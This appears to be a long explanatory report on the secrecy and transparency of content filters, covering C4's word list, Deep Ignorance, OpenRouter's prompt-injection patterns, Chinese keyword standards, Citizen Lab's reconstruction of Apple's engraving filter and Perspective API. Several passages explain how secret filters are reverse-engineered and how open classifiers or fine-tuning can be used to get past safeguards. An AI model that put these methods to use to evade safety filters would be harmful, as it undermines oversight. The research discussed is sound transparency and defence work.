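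Anyone could have run that test without knowing any of the hidden concepts, and a critic might have concluded that the developers had singled out Trump. The researchers could see which entry was responsible because they had recovered the list. The blocked images they examined were all too close to "nsfw" (short for "not safe for work"), and some were also close to "uncensored" and "18+". No entry on the list mentioned Trump, but CLIP had learned an odd association, which the developers could have reduced by removing the "nsfw" entry or raising its threshold.

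Copilot's users had more trouble recognizing a blocked suggestion, because it looks as if the program has stopped working. GitHub's description of how Copilot works lists five filters, which check for toxic language, relevance, code quality, unique identifiers and matches with public code. Copilot cuts short or discards a suggestion that fails any of them, so a missing suggestion has at least five possible explanations.

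In *Copilot stops working on gender*, a discussion among GitHub users, one user reported the problem as a bug because the behaviour was "unexpected and undocumented". Drawing on what others had written, the same user explained that Copilot stopped at banned words such as "gender" and "sex". Another user worked in the fashion industry, where databases ordinarily include age and gender. Knowing the cause saved people from searching their own code for a mistake, but it did not get the words unblocked. The discussion contains no answer from GitHub.

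Developers using Apple's software had a similar problem in the summer of 2025, when a test version began to reject questions about real countries. One developer found that it wouldn't name the capital of France but would answer the same question about Gondor, a kingdom in *The Lord of the Rings*. The developer assumed that Apple had blocked country names to avoid politics. In *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, another thread on Apple's forum, others reported that asking for the US emergency number also triggered the guardrails. Sample code for a trip planner worked only after they removed its example trip to Japan.

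The next test version answered such questions again. A developer in the thread was relieved that the release notes had listed the problem as a bug, which suggested that it had never been a policy. Until then, nobody outside Apple could tell whether it was a bug or a policy. In the same thread, Apple staff advised rephrasing the prompt "by removing words that are potentially sensitive or unsafe, if any". They did not name any such words, and a question about the capital of France contains no obviously sensitive ones.

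The published rules only partly solve this problem. Apple's guardrails may combine word rules with trained models, and the developers' reports don't show which part blocked the countries. Someone with the rules can search them for a word, but if it isn't there, something else caused the block and they can only guess what. Rules also go out of date. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a developer testing iOS 27 reported that the system refused to answer questions about Judd Trump, a professional snooker player. His surname is the most likely cause, but finding it in the 2025 rules would not prove that it was still in a later version or that it had caused the block.

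## Published filters: the C4 word list, Deep Ignorance and open detectors

When a developer publishes its filter list, researchers can measure what the filter does without first having to recover the list, as someone had to with Copilot, Stable Diffusion and Apple Intelligence. Google researchers used one published list to filter the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, a collection of web pages for training language models. They started from an April 2019 copy of the web and removed every page that contained any word from the public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".

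### Whose pages C4 left out

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues compared C4 with a version that had gone through every filter except the word list. That version had 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), while C4 had 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens. The list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, because the pages it removed were on average more than three times as long as those it kept.

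A rule that removes a page for a single listed word is more likely to remove long pages by mistake than short ones. If a listed word appears in harmless text once in every 10,000 words on average, a harmless page of 400 words has a 4% chance of containing one, and a page of 1,400 words has a 13% chance. If the rule required two listed words, the chances of removal would fall to about 0.1% and 0.9%.

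Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. The researchers then searched for words that name a gender, sexual orientation, race or religion, and measured how closely each went together with removal:

pointwise mutual information = log (share of pages that mention the identity and fall to the list ÷ (share that mention it × share that fall to the list))

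A result of zero means that pages mentioning the identity are no more likely than others to be removed. Words for sexual orientation scored highest. The researchers also read a sample of 50 removed pages and found that 36% of those mentioning "gay" and 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" were harmless, several of them about same-sex marriage or dating. The sample is small, but it suggests that most of the removed pages mentioning these words were the kind C4's builders wanted to drop.

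The largest differences were between dialects. A statistical model assigned each page to the dialect it most resembled. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

The dialect model was trained on tweets, so it may misjudge web pages. The list also includes a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed. If that word makes the model more likely to label a page African American English, part of the 42% removal rate is circular, because the same word also gets the page removed. The figure for Hispanic-aligned English would be harder to explain this way.

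Only 0.07% of pages in the finished C4 are in African American English. Because the word list's removal rates are known, anyone can calculate that the share was about 0.11% before the list was applied. The list made a severe shortage worse, but most of the shortage was already there. A critic who could see only the finished corpus might have blamed the list for nearly all of it.

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to build such datasets, because people can be hateful without using a listed word and can use a listed word harmlessly. The list's history supports their recommendation. The list was written to keep embarrassing words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions, where a false alarm removes one suggestion, whereas in C4 it removes a whole page. Publishing a list makes it easy for others to use it for a job it doesn't suit, a drawback that the usual arguments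 for secrecy leave out.

### Seven filters on the same pages

Anyone can also test a public list on new data. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran the C4 list and six other filters on web pages from August 2024. They counted mentions of people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database, and calculated the percentage of those mentions that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and from minorities such as African Americans.

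| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective (toxicity classifier) | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| FastText (toxicity classifier) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check (toxicity classifier) | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
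| Similarity to a set of well-regarded web pages | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most. The C4 list and two of the toxicity classifiers clearly fit that conclusion. The last two filters, which developers use to select well-written text, don't, because they remove a larger share of the men than of the women. They also remove far more text. A developer who used the C4 list together with one of them could end up with a higher proportion of women than in the original data.

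The C4 list also removed a smaller share of post-colonial men than of Western men. This looks like the opposite of what Dodge and colleagues found because their dialect figures are about who writes a page, while these figures are about which well-known people a page mentions. A page in African American English may mention nobody in Wikidata, and a newspaper profile of a Nigerian novelist will usually be in standard English.

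Stranisci and Hardmeier could compare these seven filters because they had access to them. They also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers do not release the programs needed to repeat their filtering. Recent reports tend to describe filtering in very general terms, such as the "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content" in Google's report on its Gemma models. For ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, the survey lists no filtering strategy at all. That count is slightly unfair, because two of the ten, Alpaca and Zephyr, are adapted from other developers' models and had no original training data to filter.

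### How Deep Ignorance built its blocklist

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the kind of detail that these reports leave out. The researchers, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, wanted to make open-weight models safer. Anyone can download and retrain such a model, so users can train it to stop refusing dangerous questions. The team tested whether a model would stay safe if it had never learned the dangerous material.

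Deep Ignorance drew its filter terms from biology papers collected for WMDP, a public benchmark. WMDP's creators had assembled 24,453 of these papers as a stand-in for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 of them, then checked whether each term was relevant on its own. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in these papers rather than in papers on general biology. This left 6,178 terms.

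Deep Ignorance required two terms from its list before flagging a document, whereas C4 required only one. Even so, the list flagged 8.42% of the roughly 410 million documents in the main training set, or about 35 million. The "strong filter" deleted all of them. Weaker versions passed some or all of the flagged documents to a classifier for a second check. The weakest deleted a document only if the classifier gave some part of it a score above 0.5. It removed 0.94% of the documents, about a ninth as many as the strong filter.

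In tests, the blocklist caught 98% of the documents it should have. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that were correctly flagged, was 58% on scientific papers and 44% when the test also included web pages.

The 98% is less reassuring than it sounds because the papers in the test came from the same collection as the papers that supplied the terms, and the blocklist had already flagged the web pages. The test therefore can't show how many relevant web pages the list missed. A reader can notice this only because the paper includes the sources of the test documents.

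The precision figures are also uncertain because of another unpublished list. WMDP used keywords to keep sensitive papers out of its general biology collection, and did not release those keywords. Leaving out the borderline papers makes the two collections easier to tell apart, so the 58% figure may be too high, though nobody can say by how much without the keywords.

### What the filtered models did not learn

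O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full data and some on filtered data. They tested the models with questions from WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of those questions right, so they first dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, without showing it the options together. Guessing gets 25% right in both versions.

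| Training data | Multiple choice | Options not shown | General knowledge (four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter (blocklist only) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter (classifier rechecks flagged documents late in training) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When the questions came without answer options, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They still beat chance on the multiple-choice version, perhaps because they could rule out unlikely answers. Their general knowledge barely changed, although the blocklist removed tens of millions of documents, many of them harmless.

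The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by training the models further on 305 million tokens of the same kind of biology papers. The filtered models' scores rose but were still below the unfiltered model's after 10,000 training steps. Circuit breaking, an alternative safeguard that trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of dangerous text, soon stopped working under further training, even when that training used only Wikipedia articles.

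O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps isn't many, and that someone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. Finding good enough text to train on may be harder, since WMDP reportedly cost over $200,000 to create. Filtering also gave little protection when the researchers put the relevant passage in the prompt, because a model doesn't need to have learned information that the prompt supplies.

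Word lists like C4's may be less useful as a safeguard, even when they remove the right pages. Two other teams had filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general behaviour such as rudeness, which a model can pick up anywhere. Other researchers can test this with the models O'Brien's team released.

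### How much of Deep Ignorance is public

*Deep Ignorance* prints 100 of the 6,178 terms in its blocklist, chosen at random, along with the instructions given to the language model that produced the list. EleutherAI's download page for the paper offers the models, the unfiltered training data and the test questions, but not the blocklist. The team also released its filtering code. Someone with access to the WMDP papers could therefore build a very similar list, though probably not an identical one.

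O'Brien and colleagues did not release the filtered training data, "in an abundance of caution". The unfiltered data is public, so anyone with both versions could compare them and extract everything the filter had removed. Anyone with the full blocklist could run it on the public data and pick out the same 35 million documents, even if the list itself is harmless to read.

The team could be this open because it filtered knowledge that EleutherAI, in a blog post also titled *Deep Ignorance*, describes as "not unsafe in itself", only a proxy for unsafe knowledge. The printed terms support this, since they include "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics", which nobody needs a leaked blocklist to find. A developer filtering material that is itself dangerous couldn't rely on this argument, but could still publish the method, the error rates and the amount removed.

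EleutherAI has another explanation, unrelated to safety, for why private companies say so little. It thinks they don't want to help competitors and worry about copyright lawsuits over their training data.

The case for secrecy is weaker for training data filters than for live ones because people have far fewer chances to circumvent them. C4's builders ran their list once, over pages that had already been written, so someone who read the list afterwards couldn't reword those pages to get past it. Someone who wanted to slip text into a future training set would have to publish it before the developer copied the web, then wait months for a model whose answers might show whether it had worked. Knowing the list doesn't help a chatbot user much either. Rewording a question can get it past an input filter, but it can't make a model reproduce a document that was removed from its training data.

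### Publishing the patterns of a live filter

OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to AI models from many companies, publishes patterns it uses to filter live traffic. The filter looks for prompt injection, which is text that tries to make a model ignore its instructions. An attacker might hide such text in a web page or email that an AI assistant will read. OpenRouter's documentation lists the regular expressions, describes additional checks for disguised wording, and explains which parts of a request the filter does not scan.

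Secrecy should help most with a live filter like this one, but hiding these patterns would have protected little because OpenRouter took many of them from a public guide by OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice. OpenRouter also tells customers in its documentation not to depend on the filter. It calls pattern screening "a filter, not a security boundary", and advises them to limit the model's permissions and require human approval where it matters. An attacker who gets past the patterns should then be unable to do much damage through the model.

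This is one way to follow Kerckhoffs's principle with a filter that has no key, because the permissions provide the protection and still work when everyone knows them. A chatbot company that wants to stop its model from explaining something dangerous has no equivalent, because the answer itself is harmful.

Customers who can see the patterns can predict false alarms before turning the filter on. For example, the filter reports any line that starts with "System:" as an attempt to imitate the developer's instructions. A company whose users paste error logs into a chat can see that this pattern may flag harmless lines.

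The filter can also record matches without blocking anything, so a customer can measure how often each pattern matches real messages. If a pattern is wrong, the customer can report it by name or exempt a known safe phrase. When Apple's guardrails blocked developers' apps, the developers could only send in the prompt and guess which word was responsible. Hiding the rule would also bring back this problem, because legitimate users would sometimes guess wrong about what to change.

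If a filter flags a message without blocking it, OpenRouter forwards the message unchanged, so customers have to decide how long to leave themselves unprotected while they collect figures.

### Classifiers that anyone can download

Some developers, including Meta with Llama Guard and Google with ShieldGemma, release classifiers with open weights. Anyone with the weights can run the classifier on any text and see the score, even though there is no word list to read. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the classifiers that guard their most capable models private.

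François, Péran and colleagues (2025) argue for releasing safety tools openly in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*. The paper came out of a November 2024 meeting where more than 45 AI experts discussed open safety tools. A developer can set a classifier's blocking threshold low, to catch more, or high, to cause fewer false alarms. A tester needs the classifier's scores to try every threshold and judge it fairly, and one of the paper's arguments is that some closed services don't provide them. A tester who receives only "blocked" or "allowed" sees the results at a single threshold, and can't tell whether a low catch rate means a poor classifier or a high threshold.

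They also argue that open tools protect users from unexpected updates. A downloaded classifier stays the same until its user replaces it, so a scientist can rerun an experiment two years later on the same version and get the same scores.

The objection is that attackers can download the classifier too, and then nobody can limit their testing. Unlike the senders in the spam experiments, they can also look inside the model and calculate which changes would lower a message's score fastest.

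François and colleagues respond by citing computer security. They quote CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which reports a general consensus among security experts that open tools help defenders more than attackers, who will often obtain the tools anyway. This only partly answers the objection, because CISA was writing about tools that both sides can use, such as programs that search for weaknesses in a network. Such a program still finds weaknesses just as well after an attacker has read it, whereas a detector can become less effective. Hall and colleagues conceded this difficulty in their own defence of openness.

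A company can recover some of the advantage of secrecy by downloading an open classifier and training its copy further on its own messages, much as each SpamAssassin server learns its own word weights. Attackers can then study the public version but not the company's copy. How much this helps depends on how different the two are, because a message that fools one may well fool the other if they are similar. The company could measure this by having two groups of testers try to evade its copy, one with the public weights and one without, and comparing the catch rates.

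## Keyword lists for the Chinese market: state requirements and reconstruction from outside

In the cases so far, each developer chose the length and coverage of its own list. In China, a national standard sets a minimum length, a range of topics and a schedule for updates. It lets developers choose the words and doesn't require anyone to publish them, so outsiders have to find them by testing. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, did this in 2021 with the filter Apple used for product engravings in mainland China and five other regions. That filter isn't an AI system, but the study shows how much outside testing can reveal about a secret word list.

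### What the Chinese standards require

TC260, a government committee on cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003) in 2024. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and other companies that would have to follow it helped draft it. Companies are to assess their service against its provisions and submit the results when they register the service with the authorities. The national standard that followed, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), took effect in November 2025. The figures below come from the 2025 standard, and nearly all of them match the earlier document. "Keyword library" is the standard's term for a blocklist.

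| What the provider prepares | Minimum size | Topics | Updates | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | 17 risks | Weekly | None |
| Questions that test the model's answers | 2,000 | 31 risks | Monthly | At least 90% of answers to 1,000 questions contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 17 risks | Monthly | Refuses at least 95% of 300 |
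| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups, gender and health | Monthly | Refuses at most 5% of 300 |

Eight of the 17 risks concern what the standard calls socialist core values, and include subversion, separatism, harm to the country's image, and pornography. The other nine are kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief or age. A library must have at least 200 keywords for each of the first eight risks and 100 for each of the other nine. These minimums account for 2,500 of the required 10,000 keywords, and a provider can choose the other 7,500 however it likes. For example, a library could meet the size requirements with 7,700 keywords on harm to the country's image and the minimum for every other risk.

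The 2024 document required a keyword library to cover all 17 risks but only recommended a size and weekly updates, and missing a recommendation did not affect the overall result of the assessment. The 2025 standard moves the library figures to an appendix marked "for reference" and keeps the 90% pass mark in the main text. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, said it was unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

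### What an inspector can check

An inspector with access to the library can count the keywords, sort them by risk and compare this week's copy with last week's, all without publishing any keywords. A bad list can easily pass these checks, since 10,000 keywords could include hundreds of spellings of the same few insults.

The test questions are more informative because they measure what the system does. The 5% limit on wrong refusals caps the false positive rate on subjects such as China's political system and ethnic groups, where a crude filter would cause many false alarms. However, the standards set this limit for the model and do not specify whether the keyword filter must be running during the test. The provider also writes the questions itself, so it can make them easy, although an inspector can read them.

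Under the 2024 document, the provider checks the model's answers separately with human readers, a classifier and the keyword library, and the pass mark is 90% for each. A keyword library with many gaps will find fewer problems, so the model gets a higher score. The human check doesn't have this flaw. For training data, the standards set a higher pass mark for checks by keywords and classifiers (98% of items) than for checks by people (96%), which makes sense if the automatic checks miss some of what people would catch.

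Everyone other than the inspector learns very little. Both standards require a provider to tell users about the service's limitations and to summarise its models and algorithms, but not to release the keywords or the test results. A user can know that the library should contain 10,000 keywords without knowing whether a particular politician's name is included. Outsiders mostly notice the filters when they block something harmless, as Chinese providers' filters did with encyclopedia text during a 2026 study.

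The 2025 standard may make some lists easier for outsiders to read. When a model runs on the customer's own device, the provider must install a keyword library or something similar on it to check the model's output, and update it regularly. Outsiders could then try to extract the library, as they did with Apple's encrypted rules.

### How Citizen Lab found Apple's rules

Apple kept its engraving list on its own servers, so nobody could extract it from a device. But the online store checked each engraving as the customer typed it, and showed a different error message for a forbidden keyword than for an unsupported character or a text that was too long. The researchers could therefore tell when a keyword rule had caused a rejection, which is often impossible with a chatbot.

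In May and June 2021, Citizen Lab sent 505,902 words and phrases through this check in each of the six regions. The test words came from blocklists that researchers had found in Chinese chat apps, games and live-streaming services, and in public software projects.

A rejected text may be longer than the keyword it contains, so a program found the keyword by shortening the text until Apple accepted it. For example, if Apple rejects "SHAMPOO BAR", the program removes letters from the end and finds that Apple still rejects "SHAMPOO" but accepts "SHAMPO". It then removes letters from the beginning of "SHAMPOO" and finds that Apple still rejects "POO" but accepts "OO", so the keyword is "POO".

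The program then added an unrelated letter on either side of the keyword to find out whether the rule also applied inside longer words. Citizen Lab marks this with an asterisk, called a wildcard. There are four possibilities:

- POO blocks only the separate word.
- *POO also blocks "SHAMPOO".
- POO* also blocks "POOL".
- *POO* blocks all of these and "SPOON".

In the example, Apple would reject the text with an extra letter on the left and accept the one with an extra letter on the right, so the rule is *POO.

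Wildcards cause many of a filter's false alarms. A customer had complained on Twitter that Apple wouldn't engrave "banner". The reconstructed rules showed that Apple's filter also matched some variant spellings of its keywords, and that it treated "banner" as a variant of a racial slur.

### Mainland rules in Hong Kong and Taiwan

Business Insider reported how many of the study's 1,105 rules applied in each region, and Citizen Lab counted how many of those were political.

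| Region | Rules found | Political rules found |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 1,045 | 458 |
| Hong Kong | 542 | 174 |
| Taiwan | 397 | 29 |
| Japan, Canada and the United States | 170 to 206 each | 0 |

In mainland China, Apple refused to engrave "human rights" and "politics". In Hong Kong, it refused "freedom of the press" and the name of the artist Ai Weiwei. In Taiwan, which the Chinese government does not control, it refused "Chairman Mao", "Ministry of Foreign Affairs" and the name of Falun Gong, a religious group banned on the mainland. Citizen Lab knew of no law in Taiwan that could justify these refusals, and concluded that much of the political filtering in Hong Kong went beyond Apple's legal obligations there.

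Every Chinese-language rule in Taiwan also applied in Hong Kong, and every one in Hong Kong also applied on the mainland. Apple could have produced this pattern by adding to a short Taiwan list or by deleting from the mainland list. The researchers think Apple deleted, because the Hong Kong and Taiwan lists contained keywords in simplified characters that customers in those regions couldn't engrave. Nobody had a reason to add such keywords, but someone shortening a longer list could easily have left them in.

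### Signs that Apple copied part of the list

Some of the mainland keywords made no sense for engravings. Apple blocked the address of a pop singer's fan forum that had been offline since 2005, insults aimed at the staff who run an online game, and ten names with the surname Zhang, most of which had no clear political significance. Citizen Lab found these keywords in older Chinese blocklists, including one from a mobile game by the company NetEase and one from the live-streaming program Sina Show. In those lists, the keywords appeared within long runs of entries, nearly all of which Apple also blocked.

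To show that chance couldn't explain these stretches, the researchers compared them to rolling at least 47 sixes with 50 dice, which has a probability of about 3 in 10³³. This comparison overstates the evidence because neighbouring entries in a blocklist, unlike dice rolls, often aren't independent. If a list has 50 swear words in a row, any other filter for swear words will probably block most of them. The defunct fan forum is stronger evidence, since two companies are unlikely to both think of blocking it. Even so, the overlap doesn't establish which list Apple copied from, and the researchers say only that Apple used these lists or related ones.

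Earlier research found that the Chinese government doesn't give companies a central list of keywords. Each company makes its own, and the lists usually have little in common. A standard that calls for 10,000 keywords gives a company another reason to copy another company's list, and an inspector who only counts entries wouldn't notice the copying.

### Apple's reply

Before publishing its study, Citizen Lab (2021) sent Apple seven questions. They included how many rules Apple used in each region, whether it had drawn on other lists, and why it blocked words such as "human rights" and a character meaning "bye".

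Horvath (2021), Apple's chief privacy officer, replied that there was no single global list and that Apple's teams assessed local laws and cultural sensitivities in each region. She wrote that the process relied largely on "manual curation" and that no third parties or government agencies had been involved. She did not give the number of rules or explain any of the words.

The reply doesn't quite contradict the evidence of copying. Horvath also wrote that the teams "rely on information from a range of sources", which could include a blocklist posted online by someone with no part in Apple's process. Manual curation is harder to believe, at least for the Chinese list, because a person who read each entry would probably have deleted the fan forum.

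### What the tests could not find

A rejected engraving proves that Apple blocked that text on the day of the test, and anyone could have confirmed this by repeating the test while the rule was in place. An accepted engraving doesn't show whether Apple blocked other texts. Citizen Lab said in its published answers to questions about the study that its method couldn't produce an exhaustive list and had probably missed some rules. It tested far more Chinese words than English ones, so the low totals for Canada and the United States are less certain. The researchers doubted that this had hidden any political filtering in those two countries, because nobody had reported any there, while several people had reported it in China.

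Nobody can calculate what share of Apple's rules the study found. A random sample would have allowed an estimate with a margin of error, but the test words came from other companies' filters. They worked well for finding rules Apple had copied and much less well for finding rules it had written itself.

In February 2022 the researchers repeated the tests with additional words from a profanity list that Apple used for its voice assistant, Siri. Citizen Lab's *Engrave Condition* (2022) reports that in every region these words revealed rules the first study hadn't tested for, including ten in Canada and four in the United States.

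The second round also showed that a broad rule can hide narrower ones. In 2021 Apple blocked every Chinese text containing a character that means "central". By 2022 it had dropped this rule, and the researchers could detect a block on a longer phrase containing the character, about the decline of a television gala. The phrase seems to come from a 2003 news article, so it had probably been on the list all along. In the second round, a rule against "love" hid three mainland rules that the researchers had detected the year before, so a reconstructed list can get shorter even when the company has deleted nothing.

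Repeated tests are much better at detecting change. Apple had accepted "porn" when the researchers tested it in 2021, so they could be sure that Apple added the rule against it later. They also found that Apple had removed 31 rules in Taiwan, nearly all of them political, within about six months of the first study. Citizen Lab interprets the removals as a tacit admission that Apple had been negligent. The timing makes it likely that the study prompted them, though Apple hadn't explained why it made the change.

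Apple kept the political rules in Hong Kong, and testing couldn't show why. Citizen Lab considered whether the law required them, or whether Apple wanted to protect customers from prosecution, didn't understand its own list, or wanted to please the Chinese government. It judged the last explanation plausible, but said a full assessment would require records of Apple's dealings with the government. It wrote to Apple again and had no answer when it published the results 11 days later.

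The tests also did not cover everything Apple might reject, because staff could reject an engraving after the automatic filter had accepted it. In 2020 a customer in Hong Kong ordered an engraving that read "liberate HKERS". The filter accepted it, but an employee later phoned to say that "higher-ups did not approve".

The same method would be much slower on a Chinese chatbot. Citizen Lab made about three million checks before it began shortening the rejected texts. TC260-003 told providers to take measures such as suspending service when a user entered illegal or harmful information three times in a row or five times in a day. If every keyword match counted, a researcher with one account could send at most four forbidden texts a day without reaching the limit, and sending one for each of the 1,045 mainland rules would take more than eight months. The 2025 standard lets providers choose the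 limit but requires them to announce it to users.

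## Hidden filters inside research measurements: Perspective API and frontier models

Citizen Lab set out to study Apple's filter, so it designed its tests around the filter's secrecy. Other scientists depend on a hidden detector while studying something else. Some use one to take measurements, and others send questions to an AI model whose answers a detector can block. In both cases, a change or mistake in the detector can alter the results of research that isn't about filtering.

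Perspective API, one of the seven filters that Stranisci and Hardmeier compared, is the best-documented case. This free online service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, scores a text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which roughly means rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training data in 29. Jigsaw has published more about Perspective than most companies do about their detectors, but it runs the model on its own servers, and users can't choose which version scores their text.

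### Old texts, new scores

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how Jigsaw's updates to Perspective affected published results. They rescored the same texts that other researchers had scored with it, so any difference in scores came from the detector.

They began with RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into an opening (the prompt) and a continuation. Researchers give a language model the openings and measure how toxic its own continuations are. In the published collection, 21,744 prompts scored above 0.5, the cut-off for calling a text toxic. In February 2023 only 11,676 did, a fall of 46%. (The paper gives 49%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

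Many of the changes were corrections. The score for the prompt "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Another 232 prompts went from harmless to toxic, and the largest increases were for prompts containing slurs that the older version had scored low. These corrections would have helped a newspaper that used Perspective to moderate comments, but they are as damaging to research as new errors would be, because scores from 2020 and 2023 are no longer on the same scale.

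The average score of the prompts fell from 0.29 to 0.19. If a team tests a technique for making models less toxic by scoring outputs in 2023 and comparing them with scores that someone else published in 2020, the technique could appear to cut toxicity by about a third even if it does nothing.

The paper on a technique called UDDIA made this kind of comparison, taking the older techniques' scores from a 2021 paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything a few months after UDDIA's publication, its expected maximum toxicity, the average score of the worst output for each prompt, had already fallen from 33.2% to 23.6%. With all the techniques scored at the same time, UDDIA also looked worse relative to the others than in the original paper.

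Rescoring also changed the rankings on HELM, a widely used benchmark. HELM listed 37 language models by the share of their outputs that Perspective scored as toxic, and it scored each model when the model joined the list. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved outputs in April 2023, when HELM was less than six months old, and found that 13 models had a different score and 24 had a different rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 35th place to 23rd because its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped three places although its share stayed at 10.1%. At least 11 models must have changed rank only because other models' scores changed.

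The update hardly changed the ranks of the models with the least toxic outputs. Lower in the ranking, scores were so close that a difference of 1.7 percentage points amounted to 12 places, so readers had little reason to rely on those ranks even before the update.

Scoring only the new outputs doesn't solve the problem, because researchers report results separately for toxic and harmless prompts, and most kept the published prompt labels. The "toxic" group therefore still included the opening about arthropods, which a model is unlikely to continue with abuse. When Pozzobon and colleagues relabelled the prompts too, the models looked more toxic again, especially in the toxic group.

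Jigsaw had an online group for announcing updates but said that it couldn't announce all of them. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore recommend that a benchmark's maintainers rescore a fixed set of texts whenever they add a model. If the scores have changed, the maintainers should rescore every earlier model, or mark the results they can't update. This detects an unannounced change without access to the detector's internals, but correcting for it requires saved outputs and a service that is still running.

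### What remains after Perspective closes

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective API's last day and cites lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw is not offering direct help with moving to another one.

After that date, nobody can score text with Perspective, so researchers can't add a new model to a Perspective-based benchmark on the same scale or rerun a published score they doubt. To preserve some of Perspective's scores, Hartmann and colleagues used it to score 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets and released the results. The developer of a new classifier can run it on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's.

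The archive contains record numbers and scores but not the texts, so users have to find the texts in the original datasets, and some posts may no longer be available. It also can't show what earlier versions of Perspective would have returned, so users can't use it to check whether a score from 2020 was right at the time.

An independent check would have been particularly useful because some developers used Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the models trained on it. Like C4's word list, Perspective flags African American English too often, so a model trained on the filtered data is less able to write that dialect. When Perspective then grades the model, the dialect's absence can only improve the score. A second detector with different faults might have revealed the problem.

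Outsiders could measure such faults. In one test, Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. But outsiders cannot tell whether the difference comes from the training texts, the people who labelled them or the instructions those people followed, because Jigsaw has not documented these well enough.

Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release the models and the labelling instructions when the service closes. Circumvention will then be a weak reason to refuse, because the filter will no longer be in use. Some risk will remain because other classifiers were trained on data that Jigsaw published and may share Perspective's blind spots. Hartmann and colleagues also acknowledge that Jigsaw may not own everything it would need to release.

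### Encyclopedia paragraphs that two providers refused

Perspective returned a score for every text, but in an experiment in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026), two companies' filters rejected the test material.

The experiment was a guessing game for six AI models. One copy of a model sees a set of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia and has to identify a secretly chosen one by asking yes-or-no questions. A second copy sees only the chosen paragraph and answers. With 1,024 paragraphs, the first copy gets ten questions, which is just enough if each question halves the remaining candidates. Potash wanted to know how performance changes as the set grows from 4 paragraphs to 1,024.

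Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, rejected every prompt that contained all 1,024 paragraphs. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, rejected prompts with 512 paragraphs and most of those with 1,024. The error messages didn't identify the paragraphs responsible. It took 105 calls to find the three that triggered Moonshot's filter, which came from articles about a class of Taiwanese frigates, the purged Chinese intellectual Luo Longji, and Simon Cheng, a Hong Kong activist whom the Chinese authorities detained in 2019. Potash confirmed that Z.ai's filter also rejected the paragraph about Cheng, but didn't test the other two separately on that filter.

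All three subjects would fit the political risks in the Chinese keyword standards, but that doesn't show what triggered the filters. Potash traced Z.ai's rejection to one sentence about Cheng that mentions his detention and a sex-related charge that he denies. Either could have triggered it.

Moonshot's filter also produced different results for the same text. It let one prompt through twice and then blocked it ten times in a row, and it allowed one of the eight games with 1,024 paragraphs. A fixed word list would give the same result every time, so Moonshot may have been using a classifier, updating its list, or running different versions on different servers.

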